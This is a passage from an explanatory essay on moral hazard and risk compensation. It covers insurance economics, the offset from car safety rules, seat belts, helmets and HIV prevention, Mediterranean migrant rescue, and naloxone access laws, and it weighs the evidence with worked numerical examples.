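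The climber meets neither condition. Her carelessness costs the rescuer money, so promising in advance to rescue everybody would lead to a total cost of 9, the same as waiting until after the accident. Committing to rescue nobody would lower the total to 7. To reach 6.8, the rescuer has to commit to a rule that treats careful and careless climbers differently, which it can apply only if it can tell them apart.

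### Care that nobody else can see

Insurers had long worried about customers who stopped being careful once they were insured. Economists took up the problem in the 1960s. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1963 why markets were not providing medical insurance as well as they might, and Mark Pauly replied with a short comment in 1968. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes Pauly's comment as one of the most influential articles in its field.

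Arrow believed that the government should provide insurance where the market had failed to. He recognised that cover affects behaviour, since carelessness can start a fire and a patient's choice of doctor affects the bill, but he treated this as a practical limit on a very strong case. Pauly thought the effect on behaviour weakened the case itself. A patient with full cover uses treatment that he would not have paid for, and the cost falls almost entirely on other people's premiums. He would gain almost nothing by using less, so using more is rational. If everyone does this, they may all prefer to have no insurance, in which case its absence from the market does not show that the market has failed. *Risk, Uncertainty and Moral Hazard* (Grubel, 1971) answered that moral hazard does not necessarily defeat the argument for public insurance.

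In 1979 Bengt Holmström gave the problem a more general form. One person's effort, along with luck, affects a result that matters to someone else, who sees the result but not the effort. Rewarding good results encourages effort but exposes the person to bad luck, while protecting him from bad luck takes away his reason to try. The best contract usually leaves him with some of the risk. Holmström also showed that any further evidence of effort, even if unreliable, can improve the contract if it adds to what the result already reveals.

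An accident is weak evidence of carelessness. In the example, if half the climbers on a mountain are careful, five out of six accidents happen to careless climbers and the sixth to a careful one. A record of how fast each climber had gained altitude would help the rescuer tell careful climbers from careless ones.

Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) showed that the standard results on the efficiency of markets can still hold when customers influence their own risks, provided insurers can see what customers do to prevent accidents. If insurers cannot see this, full cover would leave customers with no reason to avoid an accident, so competitive markets typically offer only partial cover.

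### Preventing an accident and limiting the damage

In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Becker divided precautions into self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Acclimatisation is an example of self-protection, while a storm shelter is self-insurance if it cuts the loss from an accident from 100 to 60 without preventing the accident. For a climber who has not acclimatised and has no rescuer, the shelter is worth 4, since it has a 10% chance of saving 40.

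A rescuer who removes nine-tenths of any loss also reduces the value of both precautions by nine-tenths, from 4 to 0.4 for the shelter and from 8 to 0.8 for acclimatisation. Other rescuers give whatever help is needed to bring the beneficiary's loss down to a fixed level. If that level is 10, the shelter is worth nothing to her because she would end up with the same loss without it, while acclimatisation is still worth 0.8. Help that goes to whoever has the greatest need therefore discourages self-insurance, such as the shelter, more than self-protection, such as acclimatisation.

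Ehrlich and Becker found that market insurance also tends to replace self-insurance. Someone who dreads large losses might accept a burden of 4.5 to carry the shelter, but she would leave it behind if she could buy 40 of cover for a premium of 4. Market insurance can, however, increase self-protection. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges a premium equal to the expected loss, the climber pays 10 if she is careless and 2 if she is careful. She accepts a burden of 5 to take care because it lowers her premium by 8, even though an accident would cost her nothing.

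For this to work, the insurer has to know how careful she is and charge accordingly. A rescuer that charges no premium gives her no such reason to take care. The rescuer may also find self-insurance easier to check than self-protection, because a ranger can look in a rucksack for a shelter but can't tell from it how prudently the owner will climb.

### What better monitoring would cure

As Perozek points out, an altruistic parent has an incentive problem even when she can watch everything her child does. The table shows the lowest total cost that four rescuers can achieve when a rescue costs 80.

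| | Cannot refuse | Can commit to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Sees who was careful | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Cannot see who was careful | 9.0 | 6.92 |

A camera on every ridge would make no difference to a rescuer that cannot refuse to help, because it would still rescue a climber it had seen being careless.

The rescuer that can refuse but cannot see whether climbers took care has to treat all injured climbers alike. If it turned everyone away, the total would be 7. It does slightly better by rescuing people at random just under 42% of the time, a rate low enough that climbers still take care, which brings the total to 6.92. Monitoring would let it rescue every careful climber, lowering the total to 6.8. The improvement looks small partly because the example counts only average losses. Climbers who dreaded the worst outcomes would value a reliable rescue more highly.

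The random policy is also much harder to keep to. If it works, every climber who has an accident was careful, and the rescuer must still abandon more than half of them, although each rescue would remove a loss of 90 at a cost of 80. This time inconsistency is worse than the earlier one because the people left behind have done nothing wrong. A rescuer that could observe whether climbers took care would threaten to abandon only the careless. If climbers believed the threat, they would all take care, and the rescuer would never have to carry it out. Monitoring therefore makes refusal easier for a rescuer with some resolve, but it does not help a rescuer that has no resolve.

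Monitoring can remove the need for a threat if it happens early enough. In Kydland and Prescott's example, people build in the flood plain because no law forbids it. If one did, an official who saw someone digging foundations could stop the work, and nobody would have to threaten to let a house flood. Similarly, a ranger with the authority to turn back an ill-equipped climber at base camp can prevent the accident even if he could never bring himself to leave her injured on the mountain.

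## Whether people with safety equipment take more risks

Seat belts, helmets and harnesses reduce the harm from an accident, as a rescuer does, but nobody has to decide afterwards whether to help. They therefore show how people respond to protection they have little doubt will be there. A driver who goes faster because she is wearing a belt loses some of the safety it provides. Researchers call the share of the safety gain lost this way the offset.

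### Partial, full and more than full offset

Suppose car crashes kill 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year. A new device would prevent 40% of the deaths in cars if everyone drove as before, cutting the total from 120 to 80. But drivers who feel safer may drive faster and crash more often, and the device doesn't protect pedestrians.

| | Deaths in cars | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
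| No device | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Device, same number of crashes | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Device, 20% more crashes | 72 | 24 | 96 |
| Device, 50% more crashes | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Device, 80% more crashes | 108 | 36 | 144 |

If crashes rise by 20%, the device saves 24 lives instead of 40, so the extra crashes offset 40% of the benefit. If crashes rise by 50%, the offset is complete and as many people die as before. If they rise by 80%, more people die than before. With 50% more crashes, fewer people in cars die than without the device but more pedestrians do, so a researcher who counted only deaths in cars would conclude that the device was a success.

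The more protective a safety device is, the more risks its user would have to take to cancel its benefit to her. If the device removes a fraction *e* of the harm from each risky act, she loses the whole benefit only when she takes 1/(1 − *e*) times as many risks as before. That means 1.67 times as many with a device that removes 40% of the harm, and ten times as many with one that removes 90%.

### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

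In the 1960s the US government began to require safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether the rules had saved lives. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews his argument and later studies. Peltzman assumed that drivers want "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and recklessness, and accept a greater chance of dying to get it. Safety equipment reduces the chance of dying at any given intensity, so his theory predicts that drivers will choose more intensity, but not how much more.

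Peltzman estimated the size of the offset using American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He projected accident rates forward from the years before the rules, adjusting for income, alcohol, young drivers, speed and the cost of accidents. The rules appeared not to have reduced road deaths, which implies an almost complete offset. He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents damaging property had become more common, much as in the table row where crashes rise by half. The summary of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a report on the same research, more cautiously describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

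Peltzman's conclusion depends on his projection of what would have happened without the rules, which *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* disputed. The critic reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to use for that projection. The critique also objected that some of his variables were arbitrary, some were correlated with each other, and important factors were missing. His comparison across places also disagreed with his comparison across years. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

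Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved in cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman may have been right that some drivers take more risks, but these later studies did not support his estimate of how much.

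Even if riskier driving had fully offset the safety gains from the rules, the rules would not have been worthless. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, an economist recalls hearing Peltzman present his results and objecting that driving more intensely is a benefit because it saves time. Peltzman was asking whether the rules had achieved their goal, and did not weigh all their costs and benefits. A climber who drops her precautions when rescue is cheap gains in the same way, although a pedestrian gets nothing from a driver's shorter journey.

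### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. He thought that people have a target level of risk and constantly compare it with the risk they perceive. If a new measure makes driving feel safer than the target, they take more risks until they are back at it, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. In his view, the whole safety gain is eventually lost unless the measure changes the target. Wilde believed that rewards for safe driving and punishments for unsafe driving could change the target, but better equipment could not.

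Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first because drivers thought the new arrangement was dangerous and took great care. Within about a year, accident rates had returned to their earlier levels. People evidently become more careful when a road feels more dangerous and relax as they get used to it. But the switch gave drivers no lasting protection, so their return to old habits does not show that they would cancel out the benefit of such protection by taking more risks.

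The main objection to Wilde's theory is that it is hard to test. Vrolix reports that the road safety researcher Rune Elvik criticized Wilde for not explaining in detail how people set their risk targets or how anyone could measure them. Without a separate measure of the target, the theory can fit any result. If deaths stay the same after a new safety rule, a supporter can say that drivers returned to their target, and if deaths fall, that the target fell too. Wilde also stated his theory for whole populations, and it is unclear how a national accident rate would govern what one driver does. The theory becomes testable once someone specifies in advance that a particular device does not affect the target, because it then predicts that the device will save no lives in the long run.

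### Hedlund's four conditions

In a 2000 lecture, Hedlund set out four conditions under which people are likely to "use up" the extra safety that a measure gives them. They must notice the measure, and it must affect them, either by changing how a task feels or by making them feel safer. They must also have a motive to change their behavior, such as wanting to arrive sooner, and be free to change it, as drivers largely are because the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously. Hedlund expected no compensation if any condition was missing.

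Equipment that helps drivers avoid a crash usually meets these conditions better than equipment that reduces injuries in one. A driver feels the effect of better brakes whenever she stops hard, but she doesn't feel the effect of an airbag until she crashes. Vrolix cites several studies that found more compensation for anti-lock brakes or studded winter tyres than for devices such as airbags.

### Brakes, driver assistance and roofers' harnesses

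Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning under hard braking, so the car stays stable on a wet road. The brakes meet all four of Hedlund's conditions, and researchers in Munich used them to test Wilde's theory in a study reported in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They hypothesized that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run, because the brakes do not change how much risk drivers accept.

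Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that drivers with antilock brakes and drivers without them crashed about equally often. But the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so the total harm apparently fell. Drivers' compensation therefore offset roughly all of the brakes' effect on the number of crashes but only part of their effect on harm. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the brakes in some conditions. This is stronger evidence than most because drivers were randomly assigned to cars, so careful drivers could not choose the better-equipped ones. However, they were professional drivers in one city and may have had more reason to hurry than other motorists.

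Evans compared seven General Motors models that gained anti-lock brakes as standard in 1992 with their 1991 versions. On wet roads, the cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in rear impacts may not reflect risk-taking, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. The cars with anti-lock brakes also had a 39% higher relative risk of rolling over, which is harder to explain. When NHTSA, the US road safety agency, observed drivers on real roads, those with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, press the pedal harder or accelerate more quickly than those without.

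In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) studied speeding tickets issued in 2018 to drivers of 2.6 million cars in Israel, grouped into 6,318 models. They looked at systems that warn drivers when they drift out of a lane, get too close to the car in front, or approach a pedestrian or cyclist. After adjusting for the number of cars, the distance driven and the type of car, they found that models with one of these systems had roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets. The difference appeared only among drivers prone to violations, as measured by parking tickets.

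This is what Hedlund would expect if those drivers have the strongest motive to speed. But the data cover car models rather than individual drivers, so people who like driving fast may have bought models that came with the systems. The data also count speeding tickets rather than crashes. Vertlib and colleagues cite a simulation in which driver assistance was almost 50% less effective than in earlier, idealised estimates but still prevented between 13% and 30% of crashes.

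The best recent evidence on driver assistance comes from comparing otherwise identical cars with and without it, which was possible because manufacturers fitted it to some versions of a model before others. Maheshri and Winston, who published this work with a colleague in 2025, cite it in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026) as credible evidence that even limited automation can reduce accidents and deaths. The result is based on what happened on the road, so it already includes the effect of any extra risks drivers took. In 2006, they and Fred Mannering had found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes, so drivers do not respond to every device in the same way.

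Roofers' safety gear also meets Hedlund's conditions, because it lets a worker lean further out and finish sooner. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) had people install asphalt shingles on a roof in a mixed-reality simulation. The World Economic Forum's *Risk Compensation* reports that the roof was six metres up and that workers with full safety gear took 55% more risks. In Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, the researchers explained such behaviour in Wilde's terms, as people keeping to a target level of risk.

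A rise of 55% is large, but it would not cancel the benefit of good equipment. If injuries rose in proportion to risky acts, the increase would fully offset the benefit of gear that prevented about 35% of injuries, but only partly offset the benefit of gear that prevented more. The roofers also knew they could not fall. Maheshri and Winston object to such experiments because people make different trade-offs when neither their bodies nor their money is at stake.

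### Seat belts and bicycle helmets

A seat belt does not change how a car handles, so it gives a driver less reason to change her behaviour than better brakes do. People who are new to belts may still change how they drive. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes a Dutch experiment in which people who habitually refused to wear belts wore them at the researcher's request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later with the belt on than without it.

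To find out whether such behaviour kills people, researchers often look at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Seat belts don't protect these groups, so their deaths should rise if belts make drivers careless. Vrolix describes several studies in which they did. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes, since comparing one country before and after one law cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

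Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, had a better comparison because American states adopted seat belt laws at different times. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, including surveys of how many people wore belts. They estimated that each rise of one percentage point in belt use saved 136 lives, and found no significant change in deaths among people outside cars.

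Cohen and Einav could also explain why some earlier researchers had found compensation. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To avoid this problem, they looked at the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. They reproduced some of the earlier findings when they treated belt use as unrelated to danger, as the earlier researchers had, but the apparent compensation disappeared once they corrected for the problem.

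In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates for people outside cars showed no effect. But when they gave more weight to populous states, moving from weaker to stronger enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis.

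Even if an effect went undetected, most of the benefit would probably remain. Crashes in Cohen and Einav's data killed about 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 outside them each year. A law that reduced deaths in cars by 8% and raised deaths outside them by 10% would prevent 2,800 deaths a year and cause 500, which would offset about 18% of the benefit.

Maheshri and Winston point out that estimates from crash tests and accident reports put the reduction in deaths from wearing a seat belt at 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find reductions of about 10%. They attribute the higher figures to methods that ignore how drivers behave and who chooses to wear a belt. They also acknowledge that the two sets of figures measure different things, which accounts for part of the gap. If a belt prevents 45% of deaths among wearers, raising belt use from 68% to 90% should reduce deaths in cars by about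 14%. The US government expected a similar reduction, 5,536 deaths a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated between 1,500 and 3,000.

About half to three-quarters of the expected saving in lives is missing. Careless driving might account for some of the shortfall, particularly if belted drivers take risks that mainly endanger themselves, such as going out in a snowstorm. But the shortfall can also arise without any change in driving. Cautious people are more likely to obey a seat belt law, and because they crash less often, belting them saves fewer lives than belting the average driver.

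The evidence on bicycle helmets leans more clearly against risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) found 23 relevant studies, of which 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One measured how closely motorists passed a cyclist wearing a helmet, and the other measured risk-taking by having people inflate a balloon on a computer screen, so neither showed cyclists riding more dangerously.

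Counting studies gives a weak one the same weight as a strong one. Only three of the 23 compared the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and the reviewers counted all three against risk compensation. In one of them, people who usually wore helmets rode more slowly without them, while cyclists who were not used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. The reviewers argued that the slowdown does not show that putting on a helmet makes anyone ride faster. But it does suggest that regular wearers adjust their speed to their protection, which is close to what defenders of risk compensation have in mind.

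### Protection against infection

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug people take to avoid catching HIV. It is more than 99% effective, so users would have to increase their exposure about a hundredfold to lose the whole benefit. But it does not protect against other sexually transmitted infections, so extra risk-taking could lead to more of those, just as careless driving may lead to more pedestrian deaths.

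von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning risk compensation*, followed 1,326 users in and around Copenhagen. Diagnoses of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose from 35.3 to 81.2 per 100 person-years after people started the drug. Much of this increase came from testing, since users had about three times as many tests as before. After the researchers adjusted for testing and age, the increase was 35%.

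The researchers then found that the increase began 10 to 20 weeks before people took the drug, and concluded that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more sexual risks. This is persuasive for the early part of the increase, which the drug cannot have caused, but less so for what happened later. A recent infection is one way to qualify for PrEP in Denmark, which pushes up the infection rate just before people start. When the researchers left out the last six months before the start, the adjusted increase was 91%. The drug may therefore have prolonged a period of greater risk-taking that had already begun.

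Early trials could not settle the question either, because participants in some of them did not know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo, so Hedlund's first condition, that people notice the protection, was not met. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* (Afolabi, Arrey and Poudel, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from West and Central Africa and reported inconsistent condom use and signs of risk compensation. The review did not assess the quality of those studies, and ten of them surveyed people only once, so they could not track how anyone's behavior changed after starting the drug.

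Male circumcision gives a clearer result because men know whether they are circumcised. In three randomised trials, it reduced heterosexual men's risk of catching HIV by about 60% over two years. That figure includes the effect of any extra risks the circumcised men took. Bershteyn, Mudimu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, cite a pooled analysis of trials and cohorts that found no risk compensation for at least two years, though the results of other recent studies are mixed.

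During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people worried that mask wearers would stop keeping their distance. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against this. They found tentative signs that masks made people touch their faces less and that mask mandates made people move around more. *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19* (2024), a review of 19 papers, also found the evidence inconclusive, and warned against assuming that risk compensation does not exist. Hedlund's conditions suggest one reason for the inconclusive results, which is that rules on distancing and closures left people free to change their behaviour in some places but not in others.

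### Why the studies disagree

Whether people choose protection is related to how they already behave. In ten of the 23 helmet studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without, which may only mean that cautious people buy helmets. This can hide compensation, because a cautious cyclist who rides a little faster in a helmet may still ride more slowly than a reckless cyclist without one. The opposite bias arises when people choose protection because they expect danger, as the Danish PrEP users did. Random assignment avoids both biases, so the Munich taxi study provides stronger evidence than a larger survey would.

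Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure risk-taking. Eight of the helmet studies relied on self-reports, and people may not remember or admit to the risks they took. Another eight used crash records, which leave out rides that ended safely. Many researchers count risky acts instead of injuries because injuries are rare. But a roofer who takes 55% more risks in a harness, or a driver who gets 12% more speeding tickets in a car with a warning system, may still be less likely to die than one without the equipment.

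### How large the offset is

In most cases, the newest evidence suggests that riskier behavior cancels none or only part of the protection that safety equipment provides. The 2018 review of helmets makes a large increase in risky riding unlikely, though it cannot rule out a small one. The reviews of masks do not support any particular figure for the offset. Anderson and colleagues' results on seat belts are consistent with no offset or a partial one, and the steady fall in deaths in cars contradicts risk homeostasis unless the laws also lowered drivers' target level of risk. If people taking PrEP had twice as much risky sex, they would lose only about 1% of the protection against HIV, but they would be more exposed to other infections.

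The evidence for a full offset is strongest for early anti-lock brakes, and even there the Munich drivers seem to have come to less harm. A few researchers have reported more than full offsets. Calkins and Zlatoper, whose work Vrolix describes, compared American states in 1988 and found more total deaths in states with belt laws. A comparison of states in a single year cannot show whether the laws caused the extra deaths or states with dangerous roads had passed such laws sooner. Later studies that followed each state over time found that the laws saved lives.

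## Evidence from sea rescue, overdose treatment and mountain rescue

Unlike safety equipment, a rescuer has to learn of the danger and arrive in time. Researchers can rarely run experiments on how people respond to rescuers, so they compare periods or places with more and less rescue. *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?* (2026), for example, explains that nobody can withhold supervised drug consumption rooms for the sake of research.

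### Rescue ships in the central Mediterranean

The sea crossing from Libya or Tunisia to Italy is one of the deadliest in the world. In October 2013, after a shipwreck near the island of Lampedusa killed at least 359 people, Italy launched Mare Nostrum, a naval operation that searched for migrants in distress as far away as Libyan waters. A year later the EU replaced it with Triton, which at first stayed within 56 kilometres of the Italian and Maltese coasts. After two more disasters in April 2015, Triton's patrols extended to 256 kilometres. Charities also sent ships. Critics called these operations a "pull factor" that encouraged more people to risk the crossing.

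In *Migrants at Sea*, Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2022) modelled the crossing as a market in which smugglers sell seats. A migrant's gain from a seat is ασ − *p*, where α is how much she values arriving, σ is her chance of arriving and *p* is the fare. She goes if the gain is above zero and picks the boat with the larger gain. Patrols raise σ on any boat, but they raise it more on rafts than on sturdy wooden boats, which would probably have got across anyway.

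Suppose the fares and chances are as follows. The wooden boat costs three times as much as the raft, roughly as journalists reported.

| | Fare | Chance of arriving, no patrols | Chance of arriving, patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raft | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Wooden boat | 3 | 90% | 95% |

A migrant who places a value of 5 on arriving takes the wooden boat when there are no patrols and gains 1.5. With patrols, she takes the raft and gains 3, although her chance of failing to arrive rises from 10% to 20%. A migrant who places a value of 2 on arriving stays ashore when there are no patrols and takes a raft when there are. Patrols therefore make the average crossing more dangerous but leave both migrants better off by their own reckoning.

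The equation counts a passenger who drowns only as someone who paid and did not arrive. If it gave death extra weight, fewer people would choose to cross, but the result that patrols help migrants would still hold, because a safer boat at the same fare is a better offer.

### What the waves revealed

Nobody can observe how many people would have sailed without the patrols, so Deiana and colleagues examined how departures responded to waves. Rafts perform badly in high seas, so if patrols led smugglers to use more of them, departures should have become more sensitive to waves. The researchers estimated departures by adding recorded deaths to the Italian state police's daily arrival counts. They then compared calm and rough days within the same week, when rescue policy was the same.

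Their main estimates, for 2013 to 2017, fit this prediction. With the larger patrols in place, an extra ten centimetres of wave height cut crossings by about 7% if all the boats were sturdy and by about 40% if all of them were inflatable. Records of boat types also fit the prediction. Inflatables made up 11% of crossings before Mare Nostrum, and their share was 61 percentage points higher in Triton's second phase.

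Deiana and colleagues also concluded that smugglers sent boats out in worse weather, but the evidence for this is weaker. Patrols seem to have made crossings in sturdy boats less sensitive to waves. In the 2013–2017 data, though, that estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero in only one of three versions, and only by a lenient standard.

Smugglers also had other reasons to switch to rafts. From 2015, European forces destroyed the boats they captured, which made wooden boats expensive to lose. The share of inflatables had already risen by 30 percentage points in Triton's first phase, when official patrols had pulled back towards Italy.

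A sharper test came in August 2017, when an Italian code of conduct led most of the rescue charities to leave Libyan waters. Inflatables fell from about 80% of crossings to about 40%, and crossings from Libya dropped suddenly. But some of the drop may reflect interceptions, because Libya's coast guard was stopping more boats by then and the police figures did not include those boats.

Deiana and colleagues inferred that the crossing became more dangerous and that total deaths rose. That inference relies on their estimate that a raft was at most a tenth as likely as a wooden boat to get across. The estimate is hard to reconcile with a recorded death rate of about 2% in years when rafts were common. They replied that it describes the danger before migrants and smugglers adjust to it, so it need not match the deaths that followed.

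They still thought rescue had almost certainly made migrants better off as a group, because many more could afford to go. They proposed restricting the supply of rafts and opening more legal routes, and did not recommend cutting rescue.

### Whether rescue brought more people

Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2023), in *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration*, studied how many people tried to cross, including those whom Libya and Tunisia had sent back. They fitted a statistical model to data from the months before each change in rescue policy, using factors such as conflicts, commodity prices, exchange rates and air traffic. They used it to predict how many people would have tried to cross without the change.

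The number of attempted crossings stayed within the predicted range after Mare Nostrum began and after the first charity ship arrived in August 2014. From 2017, when Libya's coast guard was returning boats in cooperation with the EU, fewer people tried to cross than the model predicted. The method can therefore detect a large effect.

The analysis could still have missed a smaller increase, because its predictions become unreliable after about two years and a number inside the predicted range is compatible with some increase. The months before the charity ships arrived included ten months of Mare Nostrum, so the test of those ships compares one form of rescue with another and can't show what would have happened with no rescue.

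The two studies disagree about how patrols affected the number of people crossing and the danger they faced, but not about the boats. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues did not measure boat types, and they accepted that rescue may influence smugglers' decisions. Deiana and colleagues inferred that patrols had led more people to cross. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues found a lower death rate during the rescue periods than before or after them. Both sets of death figures are uncertain, because boats probably sank unseen more often when no patrol was near, which would make the periods without rescue look safer than they were.

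Rescue could increase deaths without increasing the number of people who cross. Suppose 10,000 people cross every year in wooden boats, and 1% of them die. If patrols lead all of them to switch to rafts, on which 3% die even with patrols nearby, deaths rise from 100 to 300 with the same number of crossings. Evidence that rescue did not increase crossings therefore cannot show whether it increased deaths.

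Later evidence suggests that fewer people set out when they are less likely to reach Europe. Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama (2024), in *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea*, studied the years in which the Libyan coast guard took over much of the rescue work. They estimated that when the chance of being rescued and taken to Europe fell from 90% to 50%, attempts fell from about 14,600 a month to 3,400. Their model explained only about a fifth of the variation in crossings, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some migrants also switched to the route from Morocco to Spain.

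But the Libyan coast guard takes the people it picks up back to Libya. The fall in attempts shows that fewer people will pay for the journey when they are likely to be sent back, not that people take less care when someone is there to save them from drowning. European ships saved migrants' lives and also took them where they wanted to go, whereas a helicopter on Denali takes an injured climber away from the summit.

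### When someone else chooses the precautions

A climber decides how careful to be and suffers if she gets it wrong, but at sea the passengers suffer if smugglers decide badly. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues point out that smugglers choose the type of boat, the departure time and the number of people on board. At the height of the rescue effort, according to Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama, boats often carried only enough fuel to reach international waters. This saved the smugglers money but left the passengers adrift if no ship came.

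Who gains from the patrols depends on how much competition the smugglers face. In the example, suppose that a seat costs the smuggler 1 on a raft and 3 on a wooden boat. Competing smugglers would have to sell raft seats for 1, and the migrant who values arriving at 5 would gain 3. If a single gang controls the beach, offers only rafts and charges 2.5, she gains 1.5, the same as before the patrols. She now runs twice the risk, and the gang makes a profit of 1.5 on her seat. At any higher fare, she would be worse off than before the patrols.

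The evidence is mixed on which case is closer to the truth. Deiana and colleagues found that departures became concentrated near Tripoli, which they took as a sign that smugglers there had gained market power. But more life jackets were reaching the region, which suggests smugglers had to offer some safety to win customers. Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama cite reports that a place in the hold of a boat cost some migrants $800 in 2015, and that by 2017 a place on a rubber raft cost $90 or less. At that price, passengers must have received a good part of the saving.

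Smugglers are also better placed than their passengers to exploit a rescuer. Most migrants make the crossing once or a few times, but a smuggler sends boats out repeatedly and can learn from each voyage. Deiana and colleagues cite a report that smugglers tracked Mare Nostrum's ships on a public website. When Libyan interceptions increased, smugglers used more wooden boats and put fewer people on each. Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama estimated that rubber boats with 50 people or fewer became a better choice than those with over 100 once the coast guard was stopping about 60% of migrants.

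An intermediary also weakens the case for refusing help. If rescuers left overcrowded rafts to sink, they would punish passengers who had not chosen the raft, while the smuggler might already have the passengers' money. The threat of refusal would influence him only if it drove away future customers.

### Naloxone and the people it saves

The drug naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it quickly. American states passed laws at different times to make naloxone easier to obtain, for example by letting pharmacists supply it without a personal prescription. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, used these differences in timing to estimate what the laws had done. They found more opioid-related emergency visits, more opioid-related theft and no measurable fall in deaths. In an earlier version, *The Moral Hazard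 of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), they estimated the increases at 15% for emergency visits and 30% for theft.

Doleac and Mukherjee proposed two explanations. People may take opioids more often, or in larger amounts, because an overdose is less likely to kill them. Or people saved by naloxone may keep using drugs and stealing to pay for them. Only the first is moral hazard, since the second follows from any rescue of someone who then carries on as before. They acknowledged that they could not separate the two.

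Emergency visits are a poor measure of risk-taking. Critics of the 2018 version, as summarised by the health writer Jan Greene, pointed out that people who receive naloxone are supposed to go to hospital afterwards. If the drug saves 50 people who would have died at home, and all of them go to hospital, visits rise by 50 even though nobody has taken a bigger dose. But deaths should also fall by 50, and Doleac and Mukherjee found no such fall, which is why they suspected riskier drug use.

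The early laws may simply have put too little naloxone into people's hands. Until 2016, most people needed training to give the drug because it came as an injection (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024, *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*). NBER's summary of their study, *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025), reports that the early laws added only 1.4 pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents each quarter, and deaths did not change. After Narcan, a nasal spray that anyone can use, came on the market, claims rose by 9.2 per 100,000 in the states that already had the laws, and deaths from heroin and similar opioids fell by 10%. In states that passed laws after Narcan's arrival, these deaths fell by 39%.

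The larger figure warrants some caution. It implies about one death prevented for every 20 extra claims, which seems high for a drug that many people keep in case they need it, so other changes in those states may explain part of the fall. Pharmacy claims also leave out the kits that community groups give away. One Baltimore programme gave out about 500 a year until 2014 and 9,339 in 2016. Neither the laws nor the spray reduced deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids, for which one dose of naloxone is often not enough.

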